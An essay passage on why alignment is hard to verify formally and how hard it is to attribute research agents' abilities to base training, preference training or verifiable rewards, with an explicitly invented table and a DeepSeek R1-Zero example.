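Doing the same for alignment is much harder. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely and agreed that it was important long before a model solved it. Researchers have no agreed mathematical statement of what it means for an AI system to be aligned, and for this reason Wentworth doubted that alignment proposals are easy to judge. Even if a program confirmed a proof about some definition of "aligned", people would still have to decide whether the definition captured what they wanted.

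### Who gets the credit?

It is hard to say how much of these agents' ability comes from human feedback, though the broad outline of their training is public. Leike wrote that since 2022 base model training had kept improving and reinforcement learning had become much more important. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

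According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Full disclosure would not settle the question either, because the stages of training affect one another. Suppose a laboratory trained four versions of a model and measured how many research tasks each could do. These figures are invented:

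| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model only | 10% |
| Base model and preference training | 20% |
| Base model and verifiable rewards | 50% |
| Base model and both | 70% |

Preference training adds 10 points if it comes first in the calculation and 20 if it comes second. Verifiable rewards add 40 if they come first and 50 if they come second. Both orders give correct figures, and nothing in the data favours either. One could also reasonably credit the base model with all 70 points, since neither kind of training would work without it, and DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models show how much the base model's quality matters.

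Laboratories are unlikely to train their largest models four times to fill in such a table. The categories also overlap. A reward model may learn from comparisons made by an AI system that learned from human preferences, and a base model's training text may include answers written by earlier chatbots. Some of the effect of human feedback therefore reaches new models in ways that nobody can trace.

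After its base training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned only from checkable answers, and it was excellent at mathematics but poor at following instructions. This is rough evidence that a research agent's ability to follow directions probably depends a good deal on demonstrations and preference training, even if its engineering skill comes more from the base model and verifiable rewards.

Part of the reason agents are weak at choosing research directions is probably that no program can reward a good choice. A choice of direction can also take months to prove right or wrong, and papers rarely record abandoned ideas, so base models have little reasoning about such choices to learn from. Leike's team had labels for some of its fuzzy tasks and still made little progress on them, which suggests that supplying the missing judgments is not enough.
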